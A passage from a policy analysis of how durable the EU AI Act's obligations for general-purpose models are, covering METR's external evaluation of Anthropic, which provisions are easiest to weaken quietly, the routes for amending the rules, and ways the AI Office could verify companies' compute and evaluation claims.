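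Anthropic's reason is fair, because publishing recipes for faster AI research could increase the risk being assessed. But it does not apply to a regulator that keeps the information secret. The Code requires companies to give the AI Office unredacted model reports, except where national security law requires redactions, and the office can request further documents under Article 91. A legal duty could therefore let officials see the evidence without revealing it to competitors. Mowshowitz wants Congress to use a subpoena for the same purpose.

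Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR shares a building with staff of AI companies, some of its employees have close friends at Anthropic, and Anthropic can end its access at any time. Gyges wrote this in September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had already promised embedded evaluators permanent access similar to that of employees and compared them to supervisors inside banks, though a bank cannot remove its supervisors.

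The November findings weaken the charge that METR would not criticise Anthropic, but METR still lacks authority over the company. It could disagree with Anthropic about the threshold, but it could not require Anthropic to act. The AI Office has that authority, so the question is whether it could do the same work as METR.

METR's assessment took about 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks. Doing the same for ten providers twice a year would take 550 person-weeks, or 12.5 people working 44 weeks each, about a third of the office's safety team. But METR studied only one question. Separate assessments of similar size for each of the Code's four risks would need about 50 people, more than the whole team. The office could assess a few providers on all four risks, or all ten on one risk at a time.

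### The sceptical case

Sceptics can first object that evaluations miss dangerous abilities, and the evidence for this grew stronger during 2026. METR could not find the upper limit of Mythos 5's abilities, and by August Anthropic's best tests of automated research had become too easy to be informative. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure. Testing could even increase risk if a company treats a failure to find danger as proof of safety.

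The Code's safety margin is meant to prevent that mistake. If a model gets nearly everything right on a test, the test is too easy, and the company should assume that the model may be in the next tier until better evidence shows otherwise. Evaluators can also use other evidence, as METR did with interviews and questionnaires. But a strict reading of the margin would delay many releases, and companies are unlikely to adopt that reading unless the AI Office insists. The objection shows that test results should be interpreted cautiously, but it is doubtful that they will be.

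Another objection, which is largely right, is that disclosure changes little without a rule that can stop a company from releasing a model. A developer could publish an honest account of a serious danger, release the model the next day, and still comply with a law that only required publication. This is the main reason notification and incident reporting rank so low in the table. But the Code does contain a stopping rule, although each company writes its own criteria, and disclosure gives the AI Office the information it needs to dispute how a company applies them. For example, METR could not have argued with Anthropic about its threshold without the private figures from August.

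Finally, fixed procedures can displace better ones. Safety researchers who spend a month on compliance paperwork have less time to look for new dangers, and a company may prefer a test that officials recognise to a newer one that would reveal more. To avoid this, the Code requires "state-of-the-art" methods, which it defines as going beyond best practice (quoted in METR, 2025, a sample framework for developers). It also accepts alternative methods with equal or better results and allows companies to reuse assessments that are still valid.

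This flexibility will make it hard for officials to judge whether a method is state of the art. Companies that choose their own methods also do not reliably choose good ones. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic relied on a small staff survey, which no regulator had required. The better compromise, which is roughly what the Code does, is to specify what a company must find out, whom it must tell and by when, but leave the choice of tests open.

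## Which provisions are easiest to weaken

Risk thresholds rank first for reducing catastrophic risk, but each company writes its own and can rewrite them. The duty to publish a summary of training data does almost nothing against such risk, yet it would be much harder to weaken quietly. Five questions, which outsiders can mostly answer, help to predict how easily a provision could lose its effect:

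1. Can someone change it without a vote in the Parliament or the Council?
2. Could it weaken without any public document changing?
3. Do a few organised companies bear its costs while everyone shares the benefit?
4. Does compliance rest on the provider's own statements?
5. Does it need public money or scarce experts to work?

Each "yes" makes a provision more vulnerable.

### Research on why some reforms last

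In *Reforms at Risk*, Eric Patashnik followed American reforms after they became law, including airline deregulation, emissions trading and tax reform. Kelman (2008), in *How to sustain reforms*, describes the six cases as reforms for the general public that lacked the backing of powerful groups. Patashnik concluded that lasting reforms break up the old arrangement of agencies and interest groups. After airline deregulation, Congress closed the board that had controlled fares, so airlines had no regulator left to lobby for the old system. The 1986 tax reform did not last as well. Patashnik and Zelizer recount in *The Struggle to Remake Politics* that George H. W. Bush, vice president when it passed, later pushed for new corporate loopholes as president.

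A law can also survive when key provisions are removed. In an interview with Grossmann, who hosts a political science podcast, Patashnik gave the example of President Obama's health reform, which is still in force but has lost several of the cost controls that economists had considered most important.

Patashnik's work suggests that laws are most likely to be changed or ended when they are young. He cites a study of American programmes that found a 4 to 5% chance of change or termination in each of the first ten years. At 4.5% a year, the chance is about 9% within two years and 37% within ten. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act, took effect five days before the Act's second anniversary. However, American programmes are too different from EU product rules for an exact comparison.

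Patashnik also warns about policies that impose large short-term losses on particular groups and spread their benefits thinly. The duties on models seem to fit this description, but they did not change in 2026. The rules for high-risk systems did, although their costs are spread more widely. The model duties may have survived because they cost the biggest developers little relative to their turnover.

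Broad support at the start should also help protect a law, because American laws that one party passed alone face repeal more often. Cross-party support protects a law when the government changes, but the parties that passed it can still change their minds. The European Parliament adopted the AI Act by 523 votes to 46, and two years later another large majority amended it.

The most hopeful prediction is that companies will defend a rule once they have made investments to comply with it that they cannot easily reverse. A developer that has paid for evaluations and security might not want a rival to skip them. There is little evidence for this so far. Mistral asked for a pause in July 2025 and then signed the Code, while Meta refused to sign and was still asking for a pause in March 2026. That fits the prediction, but Meta may have opposed the rules for the same reasons it declined to sign.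 A signatory publicly opposing a relaxation would be better evidence, but there seems to be no such case yet.

This effect may be weak, because much of the cost of complying with Article 55 is salaries, and a company can move its evaluators to other work within weeks. Spending on secure data centres is harder to reverse, but developers need those anyway to keep competitors out.

### The routes for changing the rules

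| Route | Who decides | What it can change for models | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amending law | The Parliament and the Council, on a Commission proposal | Anything | 231 days for the Digital Omnibus, from proposal to signature |
| Delegated act | The Commission, unless the Parliament or the Council objects | The compute threshold, the designation criteria and the lists of required documentation | Normally at least three months after adoption |
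| Revision of the Code | The drafters and the Commission, with signatories free to leave | Tests, deadlines and publication | About nine months for the first Code |
| New guidelines | The Commission | How it reads the rules on who is covered | About three months from draft to final text in 2025 |
| Annual budget | The Parliament and the Council | The AI Office's staff and equipment | Every year |
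| Non-enforcement | The Commission | Whether a breach has consequences | None |

**An amending law** needs the most agreement but does not always take long. The original Act took more than three years from proposal to signature. The Digital Omnibus took less than eight months, helped by the approaching start of the high-risk rules. In *EU: AI Omnibus deal lawmakers should reject a rollback of AI safeguards*, Amnesty International and other groups warned that the law "normalises" using such packages to reopen protections. One case does not show a pattern, but the Commission now knows that it can get such a law through quickly.

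The Commission can change the compute threshold by **delegated act**. Under Article 97, the change takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects in time. An objection in the Parliament needs a majority of all members, currently 361 of 720, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against the objection.

The Parliament or the Council can also revoke the Commission's power at any time, but revocation does not affect acts already in force. If the Commission raised the threshold and the Parliament did not object in time, revoking the power would leave the higher threshold in place. Only an amending law, which the Commission would have to propose, could then lower it. Revocation would also stop the Commission from updating the threshold as training becomes more efficient, so a step meant to protect the rule could leave it out of date. The power comes up for renewal in August 2029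 and continues automatically unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months earlier.

**Scheduled reviews** don't change the rules themselves but can lead to proposed amendments. *Article 112* of the EU's AI Act requires the European Commission to check the lists of banned practices and high-risk uses every year. The Commission must also review the whole Act by August 2029, when the duties on models will have applied for four years, and every four years after that. It must review the Act's enforcement by August 2031. The reports on the full Act and on its enforcement must both consider whether the EU needs a separate agency, and both can include proposed amendments.

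The review schedule does not prevent earlier changes to the text. The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus more than three and a half years before that review was due. The reviews have also mattered little so far. The first annual one, the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), analysed 3,791 reported incidents and identified AI-made sexual images as a possible gap in the bans. But it is dated 20 May 2026, and negotiators had already agreed on the amending law, including a ban on such images, on 7 May. The report did not cover the duties on models.

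**A small budget** can weaken enforcement even if the rules stay the same. Patashnik and Zelizer list starving a programme of resources, alongside formal repeal, as a way to undo a reform. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) notes criticism of the Commission over the pace and resourcing of enforcement. The EU is negotiating its long-term budget for 2028 to 2034. *Europe cannot sleep through the AI revolution* (The54, 2026), an open letter from 59 leaders in science and business, warns that whatever this budget leaves out "will not exist before 2035". That is somewhat exaggerated, since annual budgets can still shift money, but a small allocation for the AI Office would be hard to correct later. The first of the letter's five priorities is simplification, so the AI Office can expect to compete for money while the rules it enforces are also under pressure.

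### Eleven provisions compared

The table applies the five questions to provisions on models. For the first question, a delegated act counts as a "yes", because nobody has to vote for it.

| Provision | No vote needed | Can weaken unseen | Few pay, all benefit | Rests on company's word | Needs money or experts | Total | Record by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk tiers that each company sets | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | METR questioned how Anthropic applied thresholds in its own policy |
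| Protection of model weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | No known weakening |
| External evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 | Code unchanged since July 2025 |
| Deadlines for incident reports | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 4 | One report missing, no known penalty |
| The AI Office's own evaluations | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 4 | None known |
| Duty to assess and reduce systemic risk, as written | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 | Unchanged |
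| Compute threshold | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Unchanged, despite pressure to raise it |
| Rule on companies that modify models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | 3 | Unchanged since July 2025 |
| Published safety summaries | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 2 | Unchanged since July 2025 |
| Maximum fines, as written | No | No | Yes | No | No | 1 | Unchanged |
| Summary of training data | No | No | No | Yes | No | 1 | The Commission questioned companies that had not published one |

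The totals are crude, because they give each question the same weight and some answers are debatable. The training-data summary scores low partly because authors, publishers and record companies are well organised and want to know what developers have used, while no comparable industry benefits from checks for biological weapons risks.

### What has weakened so far

The totals do not closely match the weakening that has already happened. The EU postponed the start date for high-risk systems and diluted the AI literacy duty, though each would score only 1, while every provision in the table kept its wording. Changing the start date required a vote, happened publicly and affected companies in every member state. Its one "yes" would be for resources, because it depended on standards and national authorities. The literacy duty would get its "yes" because companies judge their own training.

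Statutes have also been weakened before soft instruments such as codes and guidelines, contrary to a common claim. Since July 2025, all the formal cuts to the EU's rules have been to the Act, while the Code and the Guidelines have not changed. New York weakened a statute before anyone had enforced it. At the US federal level, voluntary testing agreements outlasted the executive order that had required companies to report.

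Some evidence supports the claim, though. South Korea's ministry suspended its fines by announcement, the Commission's Guidelines extended the transition period to upgrades of older models, and the Code's drafters dropped some requirements for publication and early reporting. In these cases officials were lenient when they first filled in the law's details or applied it, and did not later soften a text already in use.

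Non-binding texts can also have attentive defenders. In March 2025, Benifei and Artigas joined other negotiators of the AI Act in asking the Commission to reject any Code that failed to protect society against systemic risks (*Letter to Virkkunen about AI code*, 2025). Visible cuts to a statute can meet resistance too. Amnesty International's *Open Letter* welcomed Parliament and the Council's decision to restore a registration duty that the Commission had wanted to delete.

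A better explanation is that rules can be weakened either by publicly changing the statute or by quieter decisions. Changing the statute takes a broad coalition, which formed against the high-risk rules but not against the duties on models. Those duties are more likely to weaken through quieter decisions, which need no coalition. The five questions mostly measure how easily that can happen.

But people outside the Commission and the companies might not have noticed if the protection of model weights had been quietly weakened. The table's "no known weakening" for that protection is therefore weaker evidence that it has held than "unchanged" is for the maximum fines.

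### What is likely to weaken next

None of the following has happened yet.

The AI Office's power to conduct its own evaluations of models under Article 92 seems the easiest to weaken. Evaluations compete with other work for the same few specialists, and an evaluation that never starts leaves no record. If the office has not evaluated any leading model by the end of 2027, the power will have lost much of its deterrent effect, even if the article is unchanged.

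Company-set risk tiers are the next easiest to weaken. As a company's models approach a tier, it has a growing financial reason to redefine that tier. It will often have a good technical reason too, because old tests stop being informative. The AI Office would receive the new version, but it would need experts to tell whether the company made the change for technical or financial reasons.

The next revision of the Code could weaken the rule on external evaluation, particularly if companies argue that there are too few qualified evaluators. This is less certain, because the last round of drafting made the rule stricter than its December 2024 version.

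The compute threshold will probably drift. A formal increase is also possible, but civil society groups would notice it.

Outright repeal of Article 55 looks unlikely in the next two years. In September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Commission would find it hard to propose abolishing the article's testing duty soon afterwards. A bad recession, a trade agreement with Washington or a new Commission after 2029 could change that.

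### Checking what companies declare

In November 2026 three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, sent an open letter to the European Council, made up of the EU's heads of state and government. Two members of the Parliament and researchers including the computer scientist Stuart Russell joined them. According to Uuk, the letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, so the EU should build the capacity to verify these declarations, including claims about compute use and evaluation results. It also asks the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations, fines and removal from the market where needed, and to support an international Technology Stability Board that Canada has proposed.

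The letter is largely right about the declarations. Providers count their own compute, run most of their own tests and decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The Act lets the AI Office check much of this, so the main gaps are in staff and practice.

#### Compute

An inspector could compare the declared compute with what the hardware could have done:

compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed × share of peak speed achieved × time

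Suppose a developer trained on 16,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second, and achieved 40% of that speed. The cluster would perform 6.4 × 10^18 operations per second. Training the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier example, at 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP, would take about 65 days. If the developer declared 9 × 10^24, just under the threshold, training should have taken only about 16 days. The developer would then need to explain any cloud bills or electricity records that showed two months of continuous use.

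The developer could answer that failed experiments, which the Guidelines do not count, took up the other seven weeks. The office would then need the cluster's job logs, which show what ran and when, but a developer that owns its chips also controls the logs. This check could expose a fourfold understatement but not a 20% one, because the speed the chips achieved is uncertain. This imprecision matters little for the leading models, which are far above the threshold, but more for a company that has told the Commission nothing. In that case, the office would first have to know that the cluster exists.

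#### Evaluation results

To check a test result, the office would have to confirm that the company tested the version it released, repeat some of the tasks, and see whether better prompting improves the model's performance. Repeating a sample takes fairly little work. If a company had misreported 10% of its answers, a random sample of *n* answers would include at least one misreported answer with a probability of 1 − 0.9^*n*. The Code's minimum of five samples gives a 41% chance, and 22 samples give 90%. But the company supplies the Code's samples, so the office would have to draw its own.

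Accurate scores from tests that were too easy are probably a bigger problem than false scores. Martino Lena (2026) writes in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims* that companies also decide what "safe" means, what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. She proposes a public taxonomy of these choices, which would make them visible without telling companies how to decide. It would cost little, reveal few secrets and let officials compare companies, but a company could still openly make a poor choice and go ahead.

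#### Secrecy and cost

Companies have good reason to worry about sharing confidential material with a regulator. Job logs and training records could help a competitor, and detailed results on biological weapons could help an attacker. A regulator that collected such material from ten laboratories would be a more attractive target for spies than any single laboratory. The Act already requires officials to keep trade secrets confidential, but that requirement does not prevent hackers from stealing them.

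This is an argument for inspecting sensitive material at the company instead of copying it to Brussels. Martino Lena mentions a Hungarian proposal to put EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories, which could work this way. But the AI Office would need the company's consent, perhaps through a binding commitment, and the American government might object to inspections in the United States.

Staff time is a weaker objection, at least to spot checks. If each check took three person-weeks, checking ten providers twice a year would take 60 person-weeks, or fewer than one and a half full-time staff. Thoroughly investigating each provider would take many times more work, so the office would have to choose which ones to investigate. It should choose partly at random so that no company could count on being passed over.

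The specialists also need funding, and the AI Office's new power to recover its costs does not extend to models. The EU could charge large developers a yearly fee, much as New York will, but that would require an amending law. Once the Commission had reopened the chapter on models to add the fee, the Parliament and the Council could rewrite the duties as well.
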